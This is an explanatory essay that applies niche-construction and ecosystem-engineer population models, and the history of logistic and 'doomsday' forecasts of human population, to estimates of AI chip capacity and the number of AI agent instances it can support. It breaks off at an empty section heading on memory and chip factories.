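Some organisms improve the conditions they live in. The biologists Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman built a theory of evolution around this process, which they call niche construction. *The niche construction perspective*, on their school's website, defines it as organisms modifying their own or each other's niches through their metabolism, activities and choices. A niche is roughly the conditions in which a species lives.

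*Niche construction*, an early paper by Odling-Smee and colleagues, uses pines as an example of organisms changing the environment in which their descendants evolve. Some species build up oils or litter that help forest fires start and spread. Because their ancestors made fires more likely, these species have evolved resistance to fire, and the seeds of some won't germinate without one.

The theory's most distinctive idea is ecological inheritance. *What is a niche?* explains that offspring inherit both genes and a local environment that their ancestors partly modified or chose. A young beaver, for example, may inherit a pond. Unlike genes, the pond can also pass to an unrelated beaver or a different species, and it lasts only as long as the dam does.

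Biologists disagree about whether niche construction adds anything to standard evolutionary theory. Laland and Sterelny (2006) quote the biologist George Williams for the standard view: "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa". On this view, a beaver's dam is a trait like any other. Genes for building dams spread because beavers that carry them leave more offspring, and existing theory can account for this without a new concept. Critics also object that almost every organism changes its surroundings just by living. Kylafis and Loreau (2009), who use the concept themselves, write in *Niche construction from an eco-evolutionary standpoint* that it is mainly criticized as too ubiquitous and abstract.

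Supporters reply that counting payoffs misses half of the process. *What's new about niche construction theory?* argues that organisms and environments shape each other, so niche construction is a cause of evolution alongside natural selection. A dam changes which other traits help beavers survive, including beavers in later generations. Organisms also make many important changes to their environments as by-products. Seabird droppings can turn an island's shrubland into grassland, but this effect is not why genes for producing droppings spread.

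Such examples show that a model with a fixed environment can give wrong results. Standard models can also include a changing environment, though, so the examples don't show that evolution needs a second basic process. Much of the dispute is about what should count as a cause. Population forecasts don't depend on settling it, because the models that follow contain no genes.

### Beavers and their ponds

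Ecologists usually call species that change their physical surroundings ecosystem engineers. Sanders and Frago (2024) link this term to niche construction, which evolutionary biologists prefer. Jones, Lawton and Shachak (1997), in *Positive and negative effects of organisms as physical ecosystem engineers*, don't count eating as engineering, so the reindeer on St Paul were consumers. Beavers are the standard example of engineers. Their dams flood the land around them, and Franco and Fontanari (2016), in *The spatial dynamics of ecosystem engineers*, explain that the flooding helps beavers survive because they can travel further by water, which is safer than walking.

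Gurney and Lawton (1996), in *The population dynamics of ecosystem engineers*, modelled a species that must modify its habitat to survive. Habitat comes in three states. Engineers turn virgin habitat, V, into usable habitat, H. Usable habitat wears out and becomes degraded habitat, D, which slowly recovers and becomes virgin again. Gonzalez, Lambert and Ricciardi (2008), in *When does ecosystem engineering cause invasion and species replacement?*, give the equations in a form that reduces to this for a single species:

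dN/dt = rN(1 − N/H)

dH/dt = βNV − δH

dD/dt = δH − ρD

V = T − H − D

Each unit of usable habitat has room for one member, so H replaces K. The constant β measures how quickly members convert virgin habitat, δ is the wear-out rate, ρ is the recovery rate and T is the total habitat.

When almost all the habitat is virgin, each member creates βT usable units a year. The population can establish itself only if βT/δ is above 1, the same condition as s/δ > 1 for chips that wear out. The difference is that virgin habitat runs out. As it does, each member creates less, and the equations balance at

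N = H = (T − δ/β)/(1 + δ/ρ)

Suppose a valley has 1,000 sites, each with room for one beaver family. In an untouched valley each family would create half a site a year, so β is 0.0005. Ponds last ten years on average, and abandoned sites need 20 years to regrow their trees. The valley then balances at 267 families, with 533 sites recovering and 200 untouched. Doubling the building rate would raise the number of families only to 300, while halving the regrowth time instead would raise it to 400.

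Gurney and Lawton found that such a population can either settle at a stable level or go through cycles that it generates itself. *Influence of technological progress and renewability on the sustainability of ecosystem engineers* (Lopes and Fontanari, 2018) works out when each happens in a version of the model that advances one generation at a time. Cycles appear when degraded habitat recovers slowly. A large population quickly converts nearly all the virgin habitat, the usable habitat wears out, and the population crashes until new virgin habitat appears. Cycles occurred over a wide range of conditions when the recovery rate was 0.5% per generation, but not when it was 30%.

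In some of these cycles the population falls to about one ten-billionth of the number of habitat units and then recovers. It can recover only because the equations allow a fraction of an animal to breed. A real population would have died out, so the model understates the risk of extinction.

Faster breeding makes cycles more likely, but more efficient building prevents them. Lopes and Fontanari see this as support for the view that technology can avert collapse. They acknowledge that efficiency can also increase demand, which their model leaves out.

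The results also depend on the growth equation. Franco and Fontanari used one that responds more sharply to crowding, and in their version very fast breeding could drive the engineers extinct. Lopes and Fontanari later replaced that equation because its large swings may produce chaos unrelated to engineering.

If degraded habitat never recovers, the engineer population eventually collapses, as the reindeer did. The beaver valley would peak at about 478 families, assuming they fill new sites at once, and would then empty as the ponds wore out. Even so, a population can survive for a long time after the last virgin habitat has gone by living on the remaining usable habitat, which Lopes and Fontanari compare to savings.

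### When a small population can't get started

In the model so far, one pair of beavers can found a colony wherever βT exceeds δ. That is no longer enough if the engineers need each other's help to build. Gonzalez and colleagues replaced βN with γN², so that each member builds faster when there are more of them. A small population then builds too little to make up for wear and dies out, while a larger one survives under the same conditions. This is an example of an Allee effect, named after the American ecologist Warder Allee, in which members of a sparse population do worse because there are few others.

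With γ at 0.000002, the beaver valley has two balance points, at about 61 and 272 families. The lower one is unstable. A colony of 40 families loses ponds faster than it builds them and disappears, but a colony of 100 grows and settles at 272. If γ fell below 0.0000012, no colony of any size could last. A settled population would still number about 167 families just before γ reached this value, so it would then collapse rather than decline gradually to zero.

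The threshold also depends on how much usable habitat already exists. Gonzalez and colleagues show that a failed colony can leave some habitat behind, which makes it easier for the next colony to succeed. After several failures, a group no larger than the earlier ones may survive.

Plants can face a similar threshold. Kylafis and Loreau (2008), in *Ecological and evolutionary consequences of niche construction for its agent*, modelled plants that increase the supply of nutrients to their soil. These plants could live on soil that would otherwise be too poor for them, but only if they raised the supply fast enough and started with enough plant mass. When the plants could also evolve, most of the advantage of enriching the soil depended on the benefit going directly to the plants that enriched it.

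A simple model published by Cuddington, Wilson and Hastings in 2009 produced a wider range of outcomes. *Ecosystem engineering alters density-dependent feedbacks in an aquatic insect population* (Phillips, McCormick and colleagues, 2021) reports that engineers in that model could persist at a stable level, die out, grow without limit, or settle at one of several levels depending on where they started. The outcome depended on how engineering increased with the population and how strongly it reduced the effects of crowding. Unlimited growth is possible when a model has no equivalent of T, as with K = A + bN when b is above 1.

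Measurements are much scarcer than models. In 1997 Jones, Lawton and Shachak wrote that there was not enough data on any engineer species to fit a model of this kind. *Patch dynamics in a landscape modified by ecosystem engineers* later used records of beavers to estimate how many new colonists each pond produces and how quickly ponds decay.

Phillips and colleagues tested the feedback on midges in Iceland's Lake Mývatn. Midge larvae build silk tubes in the mud, algae grow on the tubes, and the larvae eat the algae. The researchers sank 48 containers of mud in the lake, each with 0, 50, 100 or 200 larvae, then measured how fast the algae grew and counted the adults that emerged. More larvae generally meant more algae, but the gain levelled off. The extra algae partly made up for crowding at low and medium densities, but at the highest density the larvae ate more than their tubes added.

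A smaller share of larvae reached adulthood as their number rose, even with the extra algae. The midges therefore raised their own limit, but not by enough for individuals to do better in larger groups. The experiment lasted about a month, less than one generation, so it measured the strength of the feedback but not the population's eventual size.

### Who builds and who benefits

For AI, usable habitat corresponds to installed capacity, and virgin habitat to the power, sites and chip production that companies have not yet turned into capacity. Degraded habitat fits less well, because when a data centre retires a chip, the building and its power supply remain, and a new chip can often go into the same place. Recovery can be quick if replacements are on sale, although newer chips may need more power or cooling than an old building can provide. Lopes and Fontanari's cycles disappear when recovery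 is quick, so their model gives little reason to expect them in AI capacity. Companies could still overbuild because they misjudge demand.

Ecological inheritance fits computing power better, because chips usually outlast the models that run on them. When a developer retires a model, its successor can run on the same chips, much as a beaver family can move into an old pond. A new model can therefore spread far faster than anyone could build capacity for it. If a developer fails, another can take over its chips, just as a failed colony leaves habitat behind, but wear limits how long the chips remain useful.

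Wilson and Cuddington (2007), in *Ecosystem engineering of public and private goods*, distinguish environmental changes that members of a population use up (private goods), such as hiding places, from those they don't (public goods), such as a warmer temperature. In their model, feedback from the environment could cause runaway growth, and populations could swing when organisms created private goods. A chip-hour is a private good because work that uses it leaves less for others. Better software is a public good because any number of instances can use a faster method once it is known.

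The species that changes a habitat is often not the one that benefits. Gonzalez and colleagues note that grass carp strip a lake of plants with no apparent benefit to themselves, though the change may help other invading species. Many bacteria release by-products that other bacteria eat, and Faul and colleagues cite evidence that models that leave out this exchange underestimate how much life a community can support. *Ecotone formation through ecological niche construction* describes how species that each have too little effect to matter can together change an environment to suit them all.

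The same separation can occur with AI. A cloud company may earn money by running one developer's model and spend it on chips that it rents to a rival developer. A model with downloadable weights, such as Kimi K2.6, can run on chips bought with revenue from other models. Each model's growth then depends on its share of the capacity as well as its own return factor, b.

Suppose two models have 100 running instances each, and all capacity comes from what they earned one building delay earlier. Each instance of the first model pays for 1.8 units of new capacity, and each instance of the second pays for 0.4, for a total of 220 units. If the owners divide these equally, both models grow to 110 instances, even though the second's return factor is far below 1. If the owners instead give three-quarters to the second model, it grows to 165 instances and the first shrinks to 55. Together they then pay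 for only 165 units in the next round. A popular model that earns little can therefore reduce the capacity available to every model, including itself.

Owners can prevent this by giving more chips to the model whose revenue pays for them, or they can accept the loss because they expect the other model to earn more later. No one makes this choice for beavers or midges. For now, people decide how much AI capacity to build and what to run on it, so AI's relation to people is closer to that of a crop to its farmers. Yukalov and colleagues cite domestication as a case of one species raising another's carrying capacity, as humans have done for some 20 billion domestic animals and for crops such as wheat and rice. Wheat covers so much land because farmers found it worth clearing land to grow it.

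Farmers can clear a field before there is any wheat to plant in it. Investors can likewise pay for data centres before AI revenue can cover the cost, which can get AI past a threshold that would stop a small population of beavers. Farmers can also switch crops or leave land empty when they expect low prices, even after a good harvest. The beavers' building rate, β, comes from instinct and changes little from one generation to the next, whereas the return factor for AI depends partly on how much revenue companies choose to reinvest, which they can change in a single budget. If AI systems did the building themselves, the comparison with beavers would fit better, but only to the extent that they also decided what to build.

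## Why did forecasts of human population fail in both directions?

People have raised their own carrying capacity further than any other animal, and they have kept records of their population as it grew. Two famous forecasts extrapolated from such records. In 1920, Pearl and Reed fitted a logistic curve to the US census and found a ceiling of about 197 million, which the country passed in the late 1960s. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve without a ceiling to world population. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, when the real population was about 8.3 billion.

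### A ceiling for the United States

*Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints much of Pearl and Reed's 1920 paper. Pearl and Reed listed conditions that any growth curve for a limited area should meet, including a fixed upper limit. They could therefore use the census to estimate the height of the limit, but not to test whether there was one.

They fitted the curve to the 13 censuses from 1790 to 1910. In its final form it was

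N(t) = 197.27/(1 + 67.32·e^(−0.0313t))

with N in millions and t in years since 1780. The curve matches the counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910 exactly, and three counts are enough to fix its three constants. It reaches half of its ceiling in 1914, so they had to estimate K entirely from counts in the lower half.

Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared the forecasts with the next three censuses. The later counts below come from Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*:

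| Year | Curve (millions) | Census (millions) | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | +1.6% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | −0.3% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.4 | +3.7% |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 151.3 | −1.8% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 179.3 | −11% |
| 1980 | 174.9 | 226.5 | −23% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 281.4 | −34% |

The forecast was very good for 40 years, and far better than an exponential one. Davis calculates in *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s* that growth at the 1790–1860 rate, about 3% a year, would have produced more than 600 million Americans by 1960.

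The curve overestimated the 1940 population by about 5 million, after growth had slumped during the 1930s. Pearl, Reed and Kish had promised to fit a new curve if conditions changed, so they fitted one to all 16 censuses and got a lower ceiling, 184 million. Both curves matched the past well, and they declined to say which would do better in 1950. The baby boom followed, and the population passed the new ceiling and then the old one.

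Davis attributes the surge mainly to marriage and births. Between 1940 and 1959, the share of women aged 20 to 24 who were married rose from 51% to 70%. The population grew by about 18.5% in the 1950s, compared with 7% on the 1920 curve. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska (2025), in *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, point instead to the United States' openness to migrants. Immigration helps explain the gap in later decades, but Davis counted it as a small part of growth in the 1950s.

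Pearl and Reed's data also included immigration, which accounted for about a third of the country's growth in the two decades before the First World War, according to *The Population of the United States, 1790-1920*. The curve's shape therefore depended partly on how many Europeans wanted to leave home, which has little to do with how many people American land could support.

American women had also been having fewer children since at least 1800, when land was plentiful. In the logistic equation, the growth rate falls only because the population is approaching its limit, so Pearl and Reed got a ceiling when they fitted it to a country where families were getting smaller. When families grew again, the ceiling no longer held, and this did not require any new farmland.

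Pearl and Reed had said that the curve would hold only without a "serious or cataclysmic alteration" of conditions, including economic and social ones. Earlier marriage is a modest change and hardly fits that description. Their warning was reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can always blame a failure on altered conditions.

Other logistic ceilings were also too low. Verhulst's later estimate for Belgium was 9.4 million, and Nautilus gives the country's recent population as 11 million. Time's *Flattened Population* reports that Pearl expected the world's population to level off at 2.6 billion after about 160 years, but it passed that number in the early 1950s. A logistic curve that Texas A&M fitted to US censuses up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million, but it puts the 1790 population at twice its actual size.

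In a 1925 address that Shulman also reprints, the British statistician Udny Yule described a simple check for logistic growth. The percentage growth rate on a logistic curve falls from the start, so a population whose percentage growth keeps rising can't be following a single logistic curve. By the time von Foerster and his colleagues studied world population, it had failed this check for well over a century.

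### A curve that reached infinity

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, accepted that crowding slows growth in most species. They argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A large enough coalition stops competing within itself and acts like a single player in a game against nature, and each new member makes it stronger. They therefore let growth per person rise with the population:

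(1/N)·dN/dt = a·N^(1/k)

The solution is N(t) = C/(t₀ − t)^k, where t₀ is the date at which the population becomes infinite. They fitted the constants by least squares to 24 estimates of world population, covering the time from Christ to 1958:

N(t) = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because k is almost 1, growth per person doubles when the population doubles, and each doubling takes about half the time left before t₀. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, but the margin of error was 5.5 years either way. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes Joel Cohen explaining that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

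The formula's typical deviation from the 24 estimates was only 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon, using the figures of his time, could have predicted the date to within 30 years. The fit is weaker for the distant past. For the year 1, the formula gives about 95 million people, while the historical estimates collected in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* (Stutz, 2014) range from 170 to 300 million. The formula also puts the first human 200 billion years ago, before the universe existed.

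The next table compares the formula with UN estimates for the middle of each year:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula: growth over the previous decade | Actual growth over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 18% | 23% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 21% | 20% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 27% | 20% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 37% | 16% |
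| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 60% | 14% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 155% | 12% |

The real population stayed above the formula's prediction until about 1994. As late as 1987, *Science* published a check of the formula titled "World population: still ahead of schedule". But growth had stopped accelerating two decades earlier. This change took a long time to appear in the total because the very fast growth of the 1960s had put the population well above the prediction. Anyone comparing growth rates instead of totals could have seen the break by about 1980.

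Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, tested the formula against 206 data points using growth rates. They found that it describes the period from about 1680 to 1966 very well, and that the pattern then reverses. Their historical series is smoother than the evidence because they discarded outlying estimates and filtered the rest. This makes the close early fit less impressive, but it doesn't affect the reversal, which happened when good annual figures were available.

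Von Foerster may not have expected his date to arrive. The paper predicted it only if growth continued as before, and ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, reads the whole paper as tongue-in-cheek and thinks von Foerster expected a control of this kind to emerge. Families have since shrunk to nearly that size, in most countries without any law requiring it.

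### Why more people once meant faster growth

In 1965 the Danish economist Ester Boserup proposed a more concrete explanation than "coalition" for the three centuries of acceleration. She argued that crowding pushes farmers to adopt more productive methods. Where land is plentiful, farmers can clear a patch, crop it for a year or two and leave it fallow for decades. As their numbers grow, they shorten the fallow, and later they plough, manure and irrigate. This takes more work but feeds more people per hectare, so a larger population raises its own carrying capacity.

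The economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), needed no hardship. He assumed that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas a year, and technology raises K at a percentage rate proportional to the population:

(1/K)·dK/dt = hN

If people quickly fill the new capacity, N grows at the same percentage rate as K. This gives (1/N)·dN/dt = hN, whose solution is N = 1/(h(t₀ − t)), which is von Foerster's curve with k equal to 1. His fitted constant implies that each additional billion people raised annual growth by about 0.56 percentage points.

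Kremer also tested this without fitting a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If larger populations produce more ideas, the regions with the most people should have advanced fastest. By 1500, larger regions had denser populations, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions are a small sample, though, and they also differed in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

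Richerson and Boyd put both ideas into a single logistic model, where the carrying capacity, K, depends on technology. One term makes innovation rise with the number of people. Another, for Boserup's idea, speeds up innovation when prosperity falls and can turn negative when people are so comfortable that they forget techniques they no longer need. They didn't estimate how large either term is, so the model doesn't show which mechanism mattered more. Either is compatible with their main claim, that long-run growth follows the rate at which K improves.

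That claim holds only while people can multiply faster than K rises. *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical maximum for human population growth of about 3% a year. The doomsday formula requires faster growth than this after 1994. Raising the maximum to 4% would only postpone that date to 2002. So the population could not have followed the curve to the end, even if no couple had ever chosen a smaller family.

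### Births fell while food increased

The acceleration stopped long before growth reached that biological maximum. World population growth peaked in 1962–63 at a little over 2% a year and has since fallen by more than half. If people had been running out of food, deaths should have risen. Instead, *How many people can the Earth support?* (Cohen, 2016) reports that average life expectancy rose from 46 years in the early 1950s to 70 in 2010–2015. The number of chronically undernourished people fell from about 940 million around 1970 to fewer than 800 million in 2017, although the population had doubled.

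Cohen also points out that population often grows fastest in poor countries with the least food and slowest in rich countries with plenty. World cereal harvests of about 2.5 billion tonnes a year could meet the energy needs of 10 to 12 billion people, but people ate only 43% of the grain directly. Animals ate 36%, and the rest went mainly to industry.

Growth slowed because women had fewer children. According to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, the UN's 2024 estimates put the world average at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself in the long run. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports a study that puts the world at about replacement level already, partly because its researchers think official figures overstate births in some African countries. They caution that the difference from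 replacement level is a few hundredths of a child, smaller than the error in the statistics.

In the logistic model, the growth rate r fell while the carrying capacity K kept rising, so the population stopped keeping up with its limit. Richerson and Boyd thought that technology was already raising K faster than people could multiply, and that this was probably unique in human history. More people may still produce more ideas, and those ideas may still raise K, but the extra capacity now goes into richer diets and longer lives instead of more people. Cohen's equations don't include choices about family size, and growth stops accelerating in them because each new person adds less capacity.

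Economists and demographers mostly explain smaller families by better child survival, education, contraception and the cost of raising children. Crowding may still have some influence. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a study that found a strong relationship between a country's birth rate and its number of people per hectare of arable land. They also suggest that people who merely perceive crowding may want fewer children. Such an effect would limit growth through people's preferences, which can change even if the food supply doesn't.

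The same could happen with AI if owners began adding instances more slowly than new chips arrived. A forecaster who looked only at the number of instances, N, might then conclude that AI had run out of chips.

### One record, two capacities

Bradshaw and colleagues tried to estimate a human carrying capacity from population counts alone. They took the world total for each year from 1800 to 2023, calculated the growth rate, and plotted one against the other. From 1800 to 1949, growth rose with population. There was no clear relationship in the 1950s. From 1962 onwards growth fell as the population rose, almost in a straight line:

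growth rate per year ≈ 0.0285 − 0.0024 × (population in billions)

The line is Verhulst's r − αN, the growth rate per person at population N. It reaches zero at about 12 billion people (range 11.66 to 12.40 billion), which the world would reach between 2067 and 2076. The earlier period gives a much lower figure, about 2.5 billion, which the researchers treat as closer to a sustainable population.

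The line explains 95% of the variation in growth since 1962, and adding random errors to the population figures hardly changed it. But world population has risen every year since then, so anything else that changed steadily, such as schooling or access to contraception, would produce a similar line. The study's data show births falling and life expectancy rising throughout. As in Pearl and Reed's forecast, the ceiling comes from extending a decline in family size until growth reaches zero.

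There is also no reason for the decline to stop at exactly zero growth. A logistic population settles at K, but a population eventually shrinks if family size stays below replacement. The UN's 2024 projections, which follow births and deaths by age, show the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly falling. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge that their line may not stay straight. They also say the Earth could not sustain 12 billion people, because people would reach that number by using up stocks such as fossil fuels.

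The lower figure has a different problem. In the early period growth rose with population, so the trend gives no upper limit at which growth would stop. Bradshaw and colleagues instead used the population at which growth was fastest before 1950. They put this peak in 1929–30, at 2.47 billion people, but the world had only about 2.1 billion then and didn't reach 2.47 billion until around 1950. Even with the right number, fast growth doesn't show that a population is sustainable. The reindeer on St Paul also multiplied quickly before they collapsed.

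They support the lower figure with a separate calculation based on the ecological footprint, which compares what people consume with what the Earth can regenerate. Humanity uses the equivalent of 1.7 Earths, and they set a target of half an Earth, which gives 2.35 billion people at today's average consumption. The result depends on the target they chose, and a target of one whole Earth would give 4.7 billion.

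The concern behind the lower figure is still serious. Richerson and Boyd note that human activity has roughly doubled the supply of nitrogen to the land, largely through fertiliser made with fossil fuels. They worry that this may have raised K to a level people can't maintain. If so, today's population could be above its long-run limit even though it is well fed. Growth rates can't reveal this, because a population living on a shrinking stock may grow just as fast as one living on a renewable resource.

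Cohen doubts that any single number can be right. He calls human carrying capacity "a specious metaphor from wildlife management", because the number depends on what people choose to eat, how they farm and what they leave for other species. Published estimates range from less than 1 billion to more than a billion billion billion, and they have become more scattered since the first one in 1679. Estimates of a constant of nature should have moved closer together over that time.

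## How fast is AI computing capacity growing, and what could stop it?

Capacity is easier to estimate for AI than for people, because five companies design most AI chips and financial reports show roughly how many they sell. Epoch AI publishes a count based on those reports, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

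### Counting the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, the researchers split the company's revenue among chip types using its comments to investors, then divide each amount by the chip's average price. They estimate that buyers spent about $23 billion on Nvidia's B300 chip in the third quarter of 2025, which at $43,000 each is about 541,000 chips. A B300 can do 2.5 times as many calculations per second as an H100, so that quarter's B300 sales came to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. According to the same database, Nvidia and Google together added slightly less than that in all of 2023.

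Most of the estimates have a 90% range that spans a factor of about two. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable and the Amazon figures the least, because Amazon discloses little. The conversion to H100-equivalents uses each chip's rated performance, which real workloads rarely reach.

The database tracks chips that are ready for installation, so some are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were running by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

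### Two growth rates

Epoch AI reports that total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. However, it fitted this trend to the capacity sold each quarter, not to the total. If growth were steady, quarterly sales and total capacity would grow at the same rate.

Quarterly sales of computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The 3.3 figure is an average that includes the 2023 surge, so 2.5 is the better guide to current growth.

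The installed stock slows down later than sales do. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. Those two figures and the total of 20 million are enough to work out the earlier years, and the last two rows extend the series on the assumption that additions keep growing 2.5 times a year:

| Year | Added (millions of H100-equivalents) | Stock at year end (millions) | Growth of the stock |
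|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9 times |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0 times |
| 2026 (projected) | 33 | 53 | 2.7 times |
| 2027 (projected) | 83 | 137 | 2.6 times |

Epoch AI found some evidence that growth is slowing further, but it was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. At least one supplier has since sped up. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth could be the start of an S-curve, but growth also falls after any one-off surge.

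Satellite images and building permits for data centres provide a check that doesn't rely on sales figures. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from about 80,000 H100-equivalents to about 760,000 in May 2026. The largest site has therefore grown faster than total capacity, as companies concentrate more of their chips in a few places.

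### Why capacity for agents grew faster

Li's figure for raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6 times in a year, counts only calculations per second. The index used to measure capacity for agents, which grew 4.6 times, also counts memory and communication between chips, as Li explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026).

Memory speed usually limits how fast a model writes text. The model first reads the whole request at once, and calculation speed limits this step. It then writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the stored record of earlier text from memory.

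Epoch AI calculates that the record for Kimi K2.6 takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. At that rate, a 128,000-token record takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. The weights take up 0.5 terabytes, which leaves room for about 46,000 of the shorter records or 2,900 of the longer ones. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, notes that long conversations can force operators to move records into slower kinds of memory. A new chip with more and faster memory can therefore run many more agents even if it calculates only a little faster.

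The number of agents that could run grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year while raw capacity grew by a factor of 2.6, so each unit of capacity could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. This is one year's result and may not last. In May, Epoch AI projected growth of 3.4 times a year for a fixed model and request length, based on trends in calculation speed and memory speed. Longer sessions could also cancel the gain. Lengthening requests from 25,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts the number of agents by a factor of 12, which would undo about 20 months of growth at 4.6 times a year.

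### From chips to instances

For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's estimate for average coding requests falls between the short-request and long-request figures given earlier:

| Length of request | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (general use) | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens (average coding agent) | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens (long agent session) | 500 million | 14 million |

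Epoch AI counted only Nvidia's two main Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's supply, so the true capacity should be higher. But it also assumed that every one of those chips was installed and did nothing but serve users, which makes the estimate too high. If the other 60% of the supply was equally good, 70% of all chips were in operation and half of those served users, capacity would be 2.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.9 times the figures in the table, so the corrections nearly cancel. The real number would be somewhat lower because older chips serve large models less efficiently.

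The choice of model matters more. Epoch AI guesses from prices that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, so the same chips would run fewer instances of GPT-5.5.

Li and Bye used a different method for the hardware built from 2025 to 2027. They estimated how many chips the forecast memory shipments could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. For top models, the result equals the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, it equals the hours of 1.9 billion employees. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so the range for top models corresponds to about 33 to 170 million agents running at once. Data centres may not be ready for all of this hardware on time.

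### Is the capacity full?

If chips sat idle for lack of customers, N would stay below K. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that demand was catching up with supply. The number of tokens processed each year had been growing about tenfold annually, both at Google and across all providers, while supply had been growing 3.4-fold.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because providers can't process more tokens than their chips allow. If the number of tokens served grew tenfold while the hardware's output grew 3.4 times, the rest of the growth must have come from smaller models, better software, a larger share of chips used for inference, or chips that were idle before. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know how large the models that processed these tokens were or how much falling prices contributed.

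It also estimated demand from the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including roughly 1 million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly allows some engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used that many, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

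Most engineers don't work at Meta or Apple, and a spending limit is higher than typical spending, so this range describes possible future demand better than demand in 2026. Even the top of the range is below the 6 billion tokens a second that Blackwell chips could supply for average coding requests, and exceeds supply only if requests are much longer. If demand grew tenfold a year and supply grew 3.4 times a year from 6 billion, engineers' demand would overtake supply in about four and a half months starting from the top of the range, or three years starting from the bottom.

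Prices are better evidence, because they reflect what buyers paid. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, and the world's capacity had just tripled, so demand must have grown very fast. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of another, both built by rival developer xAI.

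In the same period, Anthropic rationed its services by cutting users' quotas at busy hours and rewarding them for working at other times. This suggests its chips were fully used at peak hours but had spare capacity between them. The average N over a day can therefore be well below K, even when K limits N at the busiest hour.

Chips were still scarce in November, when Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reported that leaders at most major AI companies had publicly said they wanted more chips than they could get. But a shortage of new chips doesn't prove that existing ones are busy, because companies order for the demand they expect. Li and Bye warn that the supply now being built could leave a glut of agents if demand grows more slowly than the builders hope.

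AI developers can also grow by taking capacity from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, including OpenAI and Anthropic, probably used less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other systems, such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. If they start at 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples every year, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total.

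### Memory and chip factories

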